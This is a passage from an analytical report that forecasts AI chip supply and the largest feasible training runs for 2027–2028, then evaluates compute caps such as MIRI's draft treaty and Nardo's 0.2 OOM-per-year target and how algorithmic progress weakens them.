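Figures from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, can illustrate the calculation. Suppose TSMC allots 500,000 advanced wafers to AI chips in 2027. If 50 of the roughly 60 H100-sized processors that fit on each wafer work, that makes 25 million processors, the number in Dean's forecast. Dean expects the average AI chip made that year to do 2.4 times as much computation as an H100 per unit of silicon area, so the wafers could supply 60 million H100-equivalents.

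Suppose memory makers can equip only 22 million of these processors and packaging plants can finish only 20 million. Output falls to 20 million processors, or 48 million H100-equivalents. More wafers would not raise output, while 10 percent more packaging capacity would add 4.8 million H100-equivalents, at which point memory would become the limit. At Dean's figure of 550 watts per H100-equivalent, the 48 million would need about 26 gigawatts. If builders connected only 22 gigawatts of new capacity that year, 40 million could run and 8 million would lack power.

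Chip improvement matters as much in this calculation as the number of chips. In Dean's forecast, the average chip made in 2026 is only 1.64 times as good as an H100 for its area. If a new generation came late and the average stayed at that level in 2027, the same 25 million processors would supply 41 million H100-equivalents instead of 60 million, even if every factory were on schedule.

The rate of improvement also depends on which input is scarce. According to the long-run trends that Dean and Epoch AI use, computing power has grown about 35 percent a year per unit of silicon area and 28 percent a year per watt. Computing power per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. A forecaster who thinks wafers are the bottleneck but uses the per-dollar rate will overestimate each year's growth factor by about a tenth.

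### How earlier forecasts turned out

In April 2025, Dean predicted that the world's stock of AI chips would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean multiplied two estimates to get this rate: chips would improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, and packaging and memory would allow the area of silicon in AI chips to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year.

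| End of year | Dean's forecast of the stock | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 40 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | |

The totals match well, but partly because two errors cancelled out. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the stock tripled in 2025, from about 7 million to 20 million, which would mean that Dean started too high and then assumed too little growth. Dean also called wafers "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production over the following three years. AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre production in 2023, and Dean calculated that even if they doubled yearly, they would need no more than about 40 percent of capacity by 2027. Nine months after the forecast, TSMC named wafers as the main bottleneck. One likely reason is that AI data centres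 also need CPUs and networking chips from the same production lines, which a count of AI chips leaves out.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected production of AI processors to grow 30 to 100 percent a year. Sales have since grown 2.5-fold a year. If chips improved in line with the 35 percent trend, that growth required about 85 percent more silicon each year, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range.

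The study's median projection was that a single developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. It assumed that one developer would hold 10 to 40 percent of the world's chips and use about 80 percent of its own for training. The median therefore implies a world stock of between 300 million and 1.25 billion. If the stock grew 2.5 times a year from about 40 million at the end of 2026, it would reach about 600 million at the end of 2029. That is within the implied range, so the projection is still plausible.

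Epoch AI also expected electricity to be the first constraint on training runs by 2030, followed by chip production. So far, chips have been scarcer than power. This doesn't refute a forecast about 2030, but it is a reason not to treat power as the bottleneck for 2027 without new evidence. The study was right that packaging and memory would limit chip supply in the short term. Like Dean, it didn't expect wafers to limit supply.

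Manufacturers' forecasts have tended to be too low during the boom. In 2024 TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50 percent a year. By January 2026 it forecast AI chip revenue growth in the mid to high 50s percent, and in July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, declined to give a new number because it kept rising. TSMC also raised its forecast for total sales growth in 2026 from slightly above 40 percent to 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Its forecast of the equipment it would need nearly doubled within six months, according to a TSMC executive cited in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026).

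TSMC builds for less than the sum of its customers' requests because an idle factory is very expensive and customers who fear a shortage may ask for more than they need. Wei said that each customer tells TSMC the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC's plans are a better guide to supply than those requests are, though it may still revise its plans upwards.

### Longer lead times and the trillion-dollar year

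Epoch AI has argued that the growth of computing power will slow as projects get bigger, because bigger projects take longer. Its essay estimates the lead time at each scale of investment by a single AI company:

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
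| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion, a 10,000-fold increase, adds four to five years to the lead time. Epoch AI rounds this to one extra year for every tenfold increase. The delay slows growth because investors don't know how much AI will earn. Epoch AI expects them to see what each expansion earns before paying for the next, so a longer wait for results delays every later expansion.

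The essay starts with OpenAI, whose compute was worth about $15 billion in mid-2025 and was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI's estimate moves to about 2035. A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. Each 2.2-fold step is about a third of an order of magnitude, so each takes four months longer than the last: 12 months, then 16, 20, 24 and 28. Getting from $15 billion to a trillion dollars takes just over five steps, or about nine years instead of five.

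The argument depends on investors waiting for results, and in 2026 many didn't. ASML's customers were asking about machines for 2029 and 2030, and TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction. Builders can also work faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI would have expected it to take one to two years. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since that data centre opened in 2024, so the slowdown hasn't appeared there. Epoch AI allows that the effect could be much smaller than its estimate. The slowdown may still appear later in the decade, when further growth needs new factories rather than upgrades and conversions.

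Money could become a limit sooner. Dean forecasts that world spending on AI data centres will rise from $600 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027. That is a 67 percent increase, almost exactly the 68 percent a year needed to sustain the recent growth in computing power. Keeping that pace would require about $1.7 trillion in 2028 and $2.8 trillion in 2029.

The largest American buyers are already close to spending all they can from current income. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would need savings, loans or new shareholders to expand further. Epoch AI later studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The two findings are compatible, since companies with good prospects can borrow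 for several years. But lenders would have to expect much larger future profits to support spending of $2.8 trillion a year.

If spending levelled off at $1 trillion a year, each year's spending would still buy 32 to 49 percent more computing power than the previous year's. The total stock of computing power would grow even faster at first. Shortages could reduce these gains by raising prices, especially for memory. Part of any increase in spending would then go to suppliers' profits instead of more chips.

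### A forecast for 2027 and 2028

The table starts from about 43 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2026, including 27 million installed that year. Each row shows what would happen if the same single constraint determined the rate of growth in both 2027 and 2028.

| Constraint | Growth in quantity | Gain in computing power per unit | Growth in yearly installations | Stock at end of 2027 | Stock at end of 2028 |
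|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.68 | 1.49 | 2.5 | 110 million | 280 million |
| Packaging and memory | 1.65 | 1.35 | 2.2 | 100 million | 230 million |
| Wafers, if AI's share stays fixed | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.7 | 90 million | 170 million |

The packaging and wafer growth rates come from Dean, who expected the wafer rate to apply after 2027, when AI chip production could no longer grow by taking capacity from other products. Analysts' forecasts of TSMC's capital spending imply a similar or slightly lower wafer rate. They average $75 billion for 2027 and go up to $90 billion, 21 to 45 percent above the middle of the 2026 budget. Epoch AI's 2024 study associated 15 percent annual growth in capital spending with 8 percent growth in wafer capacity, and 50 percent with 27 percent. By that relationship, the forecasts would mean 11 to 24 percent more wafers a year. TSMC is concentrating its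 spending on advanced processes, so their capacity could grow faster than the total.

AI chip production can still grow by taking wafers from other products, but by less than before. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips and CPUs, already brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even if it took over every other product's share, this category could grow by less than half before it needed new capacity.

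The smallest figure in the table, which assumes that AI's share of wafers stays fixed, seems too low for 2027, because AI chips are still gaining share and two more 3-nanometre factories should open during the year. A reasonable central forecast is growth of 2.2 times in 2027 and 1.7 times in 2028, which gives about 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and 200 million at the end of 2028. The estimates under different constraints differ by only about a fifth for 2027, but by the end of 2028 the highest is about 1.7 times the lowest, a difference of 0.2 OOM.

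Some signs that a forecast is wrong would appear well before the chips do. A TSMC capital budget close to $90 billion for 2027 would support the higher estimates for 2028 and later, while a cut below the 2026 level would suggest that TSMC no longer believed its customers' demand projections. ASML's deliveries also give up to two years' warning. If ASML ships fewer than about 85 standard EUV machines in 2027, or customers start to postpone orders, the new factories will fill with equipment more slowly than planned. An increase in ASML's plans for 2028 would affect chip output mainly in 2029 and 2030.

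A fall in memory makers' profit margins could mean that supply had caught up or that demand had weakened. Sales of AI chips would rise in the first case and stall in the second. If chip sales keep rising while the power capacity of data centres doesn't, chips are piling up in storage and the forecast for installed chips is too high. A forecast that assumes Nvidia's Rubin will make up much of 2027's output could also be wrong if Rubin is late, even if TSMC, ASML and the memory makers all meet their targets.

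## Converting a stock of chips into the largest possible training run

About 43 million H100-equivalents should be operating at the end of 2026, but no developer can put them all into one training run. The size of a run depends on how many chips one developer can link together, how fast they really work and how long the developer is willing to wait:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

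The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, xAI's successor. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At 35 percent utilisation, a 100-day run on the whole site would come to:

(1.5 × 10⁶) × (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

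That is nine times the estimate for Grok 4. The result is proportional to each input, so a 200-day run would reach 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Outsiders can observe utilisation less easily than the other inputs, but GPT-4's training run suggests that 35 percent is plausible. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100's peak 16-bit speed is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at full speed those chips would have done about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies utilisation of about 31 percent. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares large runs over six years and finds that utilisation varied by less than a factor of two. Engineers kept finding savings, but larger clusters lost more time to communication between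 chips.

Small differences in utilisation still change the estimate. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, which then had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, could do 23 GPT-4-size training runs each month. The formula gives 17 runs at 35 percent utilisation, and reaching 23 would require about 48 percent.

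The type of training matters more. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and the chips stay fairly busy. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and learns from how well they score, so the chips spend much of their time on inference, which uses them less fully. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. If half of the 100 days at Colossus 2 went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, the total would fall from 4.5 × 10²⁷ to 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

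### The largest runs so far

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what xAI said about Grok 3 and about how much it had scaled up since. At full 16-bit speed, that many hours would yield 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The published estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ implies 56 percent utilisation, which is high for a run of this size. At 35 percent, the same hours would yield 3.1 × 10²⁶. Part of the difference could come from faster 8-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements were often vague.

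OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026, may be larger. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang identified them as Grace Blackwell chips. OpenAI hasn't published the number of operations or the length of the run. If 100,000 Blackwells equal 250,000 H100s, they would do about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 35 percent utilisation, 50 percent more than Grok 4. If Huang was again counting each Blackwell as two GPUs, the total would be half that.

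Both runs seem small beside the long-term trend. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Epoch AI showed in 2024 that growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3 would have predicted the training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra fairly well. Extending that growth to September 2026 gives 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Astra would have needed nearly eight months on 250,000 H100-equivalents to reach even the lower figure. Growth may already have slowed, or a developer may have done a larger run without disclosing it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the leading closed models have been limited since early 2025.

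A shortage of chips in one place would explain a lull. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs at least 200,000 GPUs. By the formula, 200,000 H100s would take about 165 days, and few developers had that many to spare until recently. Huang said another 400,000 GPUs were coming online for OpenAI. If they are also Blackwells, they equal about a million H100s and could do 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That would put OpenAI's next large run back within the range of the trend.

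### Why training compute has grown faster than chip supply

Longer runs account for part of the gap between the fivefold yearly growth in training compute and the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. Epoch AI found that the duration of the largest runs rose by a factor of 1.4 a year, based on 38 models released after 2020. That leaves a factor of 5 ÷ (2.5 × 1.4), or about 1.4. In orders of magnitude per year:

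0.70 (training compute) = 0.40 (chip supply) + 0.15 (duration) + 0.15 (everything else)

"Everything else" covers the share of the world's chips in the largest run, utilisation and numerical precision. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1 times a year among 22 models for which it is known, with a 90 percent interval from no growth to 1.2. The largest run's share of chips has probably risen too, at least recently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so OpenAI's share of the total rose by about a third. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles speed, which adds a factor of 1.15 a year when spread over five years. Together, these three gains multiply to about 1.7 a year, more than the calculation needs. But not every developer made all three. In their sample of models from two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu found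 only one whose developer said it had used 8-bit training.

The split also depends on the years compared. Chip supply has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would leave a yearly factor of only 1.1 for everything else. The stock of Nvidia chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which would leave about 1.55. The fivefold trend starts in 2020, so the Nvidia comparison fits its dates best, though it leaves out Google's chips.

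Direct measurements suggest that a rising share of the world's chips explains less of the growth. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of the run by 1.53. The clusters' combined peak speed therefore grew 1.69 × 1.41, or 2.4 times a year, almost exactly as fast as the stock of Nvidia chips. These figures imply that the largest clusters' share of the world's supply hardly rose over the whole period, and that most of the extra growth came from longer runs. However, the three factors multiply to only 3.6, while total training compute for the same group grew 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes the mismatch to models with missing figures, so the share could have risen modestly without showing up in the three factors.

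### How long a run is worth continuing

Developers have good reasons not to train for years at a time. Suppose a company wants a finished model on a certain date. It can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power, so a year's wait makes the same spending 3 × 1.35, or about 4.05, times as productive. A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before the deadline, which makes its result proportional to:

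L × 4.05^(−L)

This is largest when *L* is 1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Any longer run would achieve less than one that started later with better hardware and methods.

The peak is quite flat. A run of six months or a year achieves about 94 percent as much as one of 8.6 months, and even an 18-month run achieves 70 percent. Developers could therefore exceed the limit without much loss if they had a reason to, such as a shortage of chips, or stop well short of it to sell the model sooner. Epoch AI's range for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The calculation also fixes a run's methods at the start, although Epoch AI thinks developers could add newly bought chips partway through.

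If the largest training runs keep lengthening at the recent rate, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies that they last about 7.5 months now, so they can lengthen by only another 15 percent before reaching the limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a limit of one year instead, which moves the date back to around 2029.

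A training cap could make longer runs worthwhile. If algorithms improved only twofold a year because developers could no longer test ideas in very large runs, the best run length would rise to about 12 months. Estimates of what developers could do after a cap should therefore not assume 100-day runs just because GPT-4 took that long. In 8.6 months, Colossus 2 could perform a run of 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 2.6 times what it could do in 100 days.

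### How much of the world's supply one run can use

Colossus 2 holds about 3.5 percent of the H100-equivalents that should be operating at the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, or 3.7 percent of a world stock of 100 million. The largest site has grown rapidly since 2024, but on these projections its share of total supply will barely change between the end of 2026 and early 2028. A developer who wants a larger share for one run will have to connect several sites.

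Joining sites raises the ceiling by a limited amount. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach about a million H100-equivalents in November 2026. Four other American sites that OpenAI uses, some of them shared with Microsoft, together had about 1.55 million. A run across all five could be about 2.5 times as large as one at Abilene alone, if slower links between the sites didn't reduce utilisation. OpenAI could make this gain of 0.4 OOM only once. Afterwards, its largest run could grow only as fast as its total number of chips.

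Evidence that developers can train across several campuses at full scale is mixed. Epoch AI says this is uncommon and has been demonstrated only with smaller models. It also says that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were trained across several clusters. Both claims can be true because one campus can contain more than one cluster.

A developer can use at most the chips it holds, and even the largest developers hold a minority of the world's chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of those in operation, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, but about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business, and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, shared the rest with products such as recommendation systems. If one developer held 25 percent of the world's chips and put 80 percent of them into a single run,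 the run would use 20 percent of the world total. That is a generous upper limit, because the company would have to stop most of its research and turn away most of its customers for months.

### When growth will slow

Suppose training runs stop getting longer in May 2027 and chip supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year, the share of the world's chips in the largest run would have to double every year, unless utilisation or precision improved. If the share grew 1.4-fold a year instead, training compute would grow 3.5-fold a year. The table shows when the share would reach 20 percent in each case.

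| Share of world supply in the largest run, May 2027 | Share doubles each year | Share grows 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | late 2031 | 2036 |
| 4 percent | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| 10 percent | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |

The first row is close to GPT-6 Astra, whose 250,000 H100-equivalents were about 1 percent of the stock in mid-2026. The second corresponds to a run that uses all the chips at the largest single site, and the third to a run that uses nearly all the chips of a company of OpenAI's size. Once the share of the stock used in one run reaches its ceiling, training compute can grow only about as fast as the stock. If the stock doubled each year, which is roughly the central forecast for 2028, developers would have to raise the share 2.5-fold a year to sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute. They would then reach the ceiling in late 2030, early 2029 or early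 2028.

The faster column is unlikely to last long. Measurements since 2018 don't suggest that the share has ever doubled year after year, although a developer starting from 1 percent could double it once or twice by filling a new site. Growth in training compute will probably fall to about 3.5 times a year after 2027, and then towards 2.5 or less around the end of the decade. Epoch AI reaches similar dates by looking at companies instead of runs. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute and their compute grows a third faster than the world's, they will have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year.

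Developers may have already used up one hardware overhang, over several years in the 2010s. Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest training runs grew 6.9-fold a year from 2010 to mid-2020, but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. One possible explanation is that early experiments used only a small part of the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs reached about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, and the size of the slowdown depends on how it treats two unusually large game-playing systems.

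### Errors in converting chips to compute

Treating the world's stock of chips as one cluster causes the largest error in this conversion. All 43 million H100-equivalents could do 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, which is 29 times (1.5 OOM) more than the figure for Colossus 2. But the chips belong to competing companies, are spread across hundreds of buildings and are mostly used for other work. Epoch AI estimates that even the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Only a government that could force owners to pool their chips would come closer to using the whole stock for one training run.

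Even the chips in a single data centre may not all be available for one training run. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI. The 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the worked example assumes that a single developer has the whole site.

Confusing 8-bit with 16-bit speed changes the result by a factor of two, or 0.30 OOM. Multiplying the 1.5 million H100-equivalents by an H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second gives 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the 100-day run. This is correct if the developer trains in 8-bit at the same utilisation, but double the correct figure if it trains in 16-bit. A cap that counts operations without specifying precision has the same ambiguity, since an 8-bit operation uses as much of the allowance as a 16-bit one but takes half the time.

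A company's largest training run uses only part of its research budget. Denain and Wu found that final training runs, which produce the released models, accounted for 9.6 percent of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its rival MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Converting the whole budget into one run therefore overestimates the run's size by a factor of four to ten. Counting only final runs, however, greatly understates developers' computing power. OpenAI's 2024 figures imply that it could have paid for about ten times as much final training by giving up all its other research and development computing.

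These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably higher. Experiments fail, wait in queues and need debugging, so they do fewer operations per dollar than a final run. A company that moved its research chips into one long run would gain somewhat more FLOP than expected from the spending figures.

Estimates of undisclosed training compute can be wrong by more than any of these factors except the first. Epoch AI labels its training-compute figures "confident" if they should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within 10 and "speculative" if within 30. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI has inferred a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. That works only if developers get similar results from the same compute, so it overestimates the compute used by a company with unusually efficient methods.

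Recent news about Anthropic shows how large that error could be. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays the company's statement that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A commenter points out that the statement covers most Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even so, some models that advanced the state of the art used at most a fifth of Grok 4's compute, and Colossus 2 could do 45 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. An analyst who estimated those models' training compute from their scores, assuming methods no better than xAI's in 2025, would have arrived at a figure several times too high.

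## Setting the cap and adjusting it for better algorithms

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed Anthropic to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic accepted a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on large AI developers. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, because the higher threshold misses some capable models.

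Whoever sets a cap must decide where the limit starts and how to allow for better algorithms. The simplest cap is a fixed ceiling on training compute. Other proposals would raise the ceiling on a schedule, limit the share of a company's compute that goes into development, or limit how capable a model may be.

### A fixed ceiling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI far smarter than people, has drafted one of the strictest proposals. Its treaty, set out in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. At 35 percent utilisation, about 330 H100s can do 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and three or four can do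 10²².

The ceiling is about one five-hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think a ceiling that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also note that some strong models needed only slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). By the time governments signed a treaty, better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute. The draft therefore lets governments change the thresholds later and restricts research on algorithms as well as training.

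Regulators also have more work each year under a fixed ceiling. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds in existing rules, which impose duties on developers but don't forbid training. In April 2025 they counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and they expected 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Under the MIRI draft, the same growth would occur in the band that needs approval. If computing power per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, a training run of a given size will cost 70 percent less after three years, so many more organisations will be able to afford one.

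Kumar and Manning found that a threshold tied to the largest run so far would keep the number of models it covers steadier. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. This works for reporting duties, but not for a cap. If developers could always train slightly above the previous record, each new record would raise the limit for the next run.

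### A ceiling that rises by 0.2 OOM a year

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for a cap that rises at an adjustable rate. Nobody knows in advance when a slowdown will be most useful, and pausing completely too early stops researchers from finding out. With an adjustable rate, governments can slow development further as evidence of danger accumulates.

The best-known target of this kind comes from Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. It would limit the growth of the largest training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 58 percent, from 2020 to 2050. Nardo modelled it on the climate movement's 2°C target and deliberately proposed no policy for meeting it, so that people who favoured different policies could support the same number. Training compute was then growing by about 0.5 OOM a year. The limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022:

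maximum training compute in year *y* = 10²⁴ × 10^(0.2 × (*y* − 2022)) FLOP

For 2026 this gives 10²⁴·⁸, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit reaches 10²⁵ in 2027 and 10²⁶ in 2032.

Nardo estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the limit would not have allowed until March 2029. It would not have allowed Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP until mid-2035. The limit would therefore have stopped growth in frontier training compute for years before allowing slower growth. If the limit instead started from Grok 4's compute in 2026, it would be 79 times higher (1.9 OOM) in every year. That is more than nine years of permitted growth, so the starting point matters more at first than the growth rate.

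Nardo set the starting date to 1 January 2022 because a limit based on the day of the negotiations would reward anyone who delayed them. A commenter objected that countries without a model like GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo replied that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though it let some countries keep their weapons. The commenter answered that those countries could threaten others into complying, but OpenAI could not.

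#### Whether the limit would outpace hardware

Nardo also claimed that 0.2 OOM a year is faster than hardware improves. This would help prevent an overhang, because the limit would rise faster than the available computing power. Nardo compared the target with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, or grows by 0.15 OOM a year. Performance per dollar has recently grown by 0.17 OOM a year, which is also slower than the limit.

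The claim does not hold for the total supply of chips, because buyers also spend more each year. The computing power of chips sold has grown by 0.40 OOM a year, twice the limit of 0.20 OOM (58 percent). If performance per dollar kept improving at the recent rate, spending could grow by at most 6 percent a year without pushing supply over the limit, compared with 68 percent recently.

Kumar and Manning swap the two annual factors in Dean's forecast of chip supply, attributing 1.65 to better chips and 1.35 to more chips. The correct figure for chip efficiency is 1.35, or 0.13 OOM a year. The swap doesn't affect the total, but using 1.65 for efficiency, or 0.22 OOM a year, would make the limit look slower than chip improvement alone.

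One commenter advised letting the limit grow slightly faster than Moore's law. The commenter expected AI's computing power to grow only about as fast as computing in general once AI used a large share of the world's computers. Growth is faster now because AI's share is still rising. A limit that grew more slowly than the long-run rate would leave a permanent overhang, which someone could exploit to build a much better model than anyone else's. If the limit grew slightly faster than that rate, developers could close the gap slowly. Another commenter pointed out that Nardo's limit, which doubles every 18 months, already meets this condition.

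The advice makes sense once spending on AI chips has levelled off, but until then the limit would fall further behind supply each year. Even afterwards, if supply grew only as fast as performance per dollar, at 0.17 OOM a year, the limit would gain on it by just 0.03 OOM a year. A third participant thought some overhang might be acceptable, because stopping people from exploiting it could be easier than making AI safe on a very short schedule.

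#### The effective training footprint

Nardo suggested measuring compliance by a model's "effective training footprint". This starts with all the operations used to train the model from scratch. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the new model inherits the old one's footprint. The footprint of a system made of several models is the sum of their footprints. Without these rules, a developer could split one illegal run into several legal ones.

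Under another rule, if a new method needs only a third as much compute to reach the same score, the footprint of every model trained with it triples. This makes the target far stricter than Nardo's yearly limits would be alone. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be 81 times as efficient in 2026 as in 2022. The 2026 limit of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow only 7.8 × 10²² actual operations. That is about a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and about 26 H100s could do it in 100 days.

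Without the adjustment, effective compute could grow by a factor of 1.58 × 3, or 4.8, each year. Nardo left the footprint out of the target's formal statement and offered it only as one possible measure. Anyone who cites the target should therefore say whether it applies to actual operations or effective compute.

### How better algorithms weaken a cap

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers find, for example, a better network design, cleaner training data or a more stable training method. Researchers can't measure the total gain directly. Epoch AI estimates it from the trend in leading models' capabilities and data on their training compute. It calculates how much of the improvement extra compute can explain and attributes the rest to better software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to the way economists estimate technological progress,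 as the growth in output that extra inputs don't explain.

Errors in estimated training compute therefore become errors in estimated efficiency. If analysts thought a model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and it took 10²⁶, they would underestimate the efficiency of its developer's algorithms by a factor of five.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, regardless of the rules on training, a developer under a fixed cap would have 27 times as much effective compute after three years. To hold effective compute steady, regulators would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOM).

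| Rule for the largest run | Yearly change in training compute | Yearly growth in effective compute | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, recent trend | × 5 | × 15 | × 3,400 |
| Rises by 0.2 OOM a year | × 1.58 | × 4.8 | × 110 |
| Fixed | × 1 | × 3 | × 27 |
| Effective compute rises by 0.2 OOM a year | × 0.53 | × 1.58 | × 4 |
| Effective compute held steady | × 0.33 | × 1 | × 1 |

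A fixed cap removes about 60 percent of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Nardo's limit, applied to actual operations, removes about 40 percent.

A falling cap soon becomes hard to enforce. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 33,000 H100s for 100 days, and few buildings hold that many. At 0.48 OOM a year, the cap would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years. Inspectors would then have to find clusters of 330 H100s, which a medium-sized company could own. This is one reason to restrict research on algorithms, as the MIRI draft does, although research is harder to inspect than large data centres.

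Regulators could also adjust the cap each year according to measured progress:

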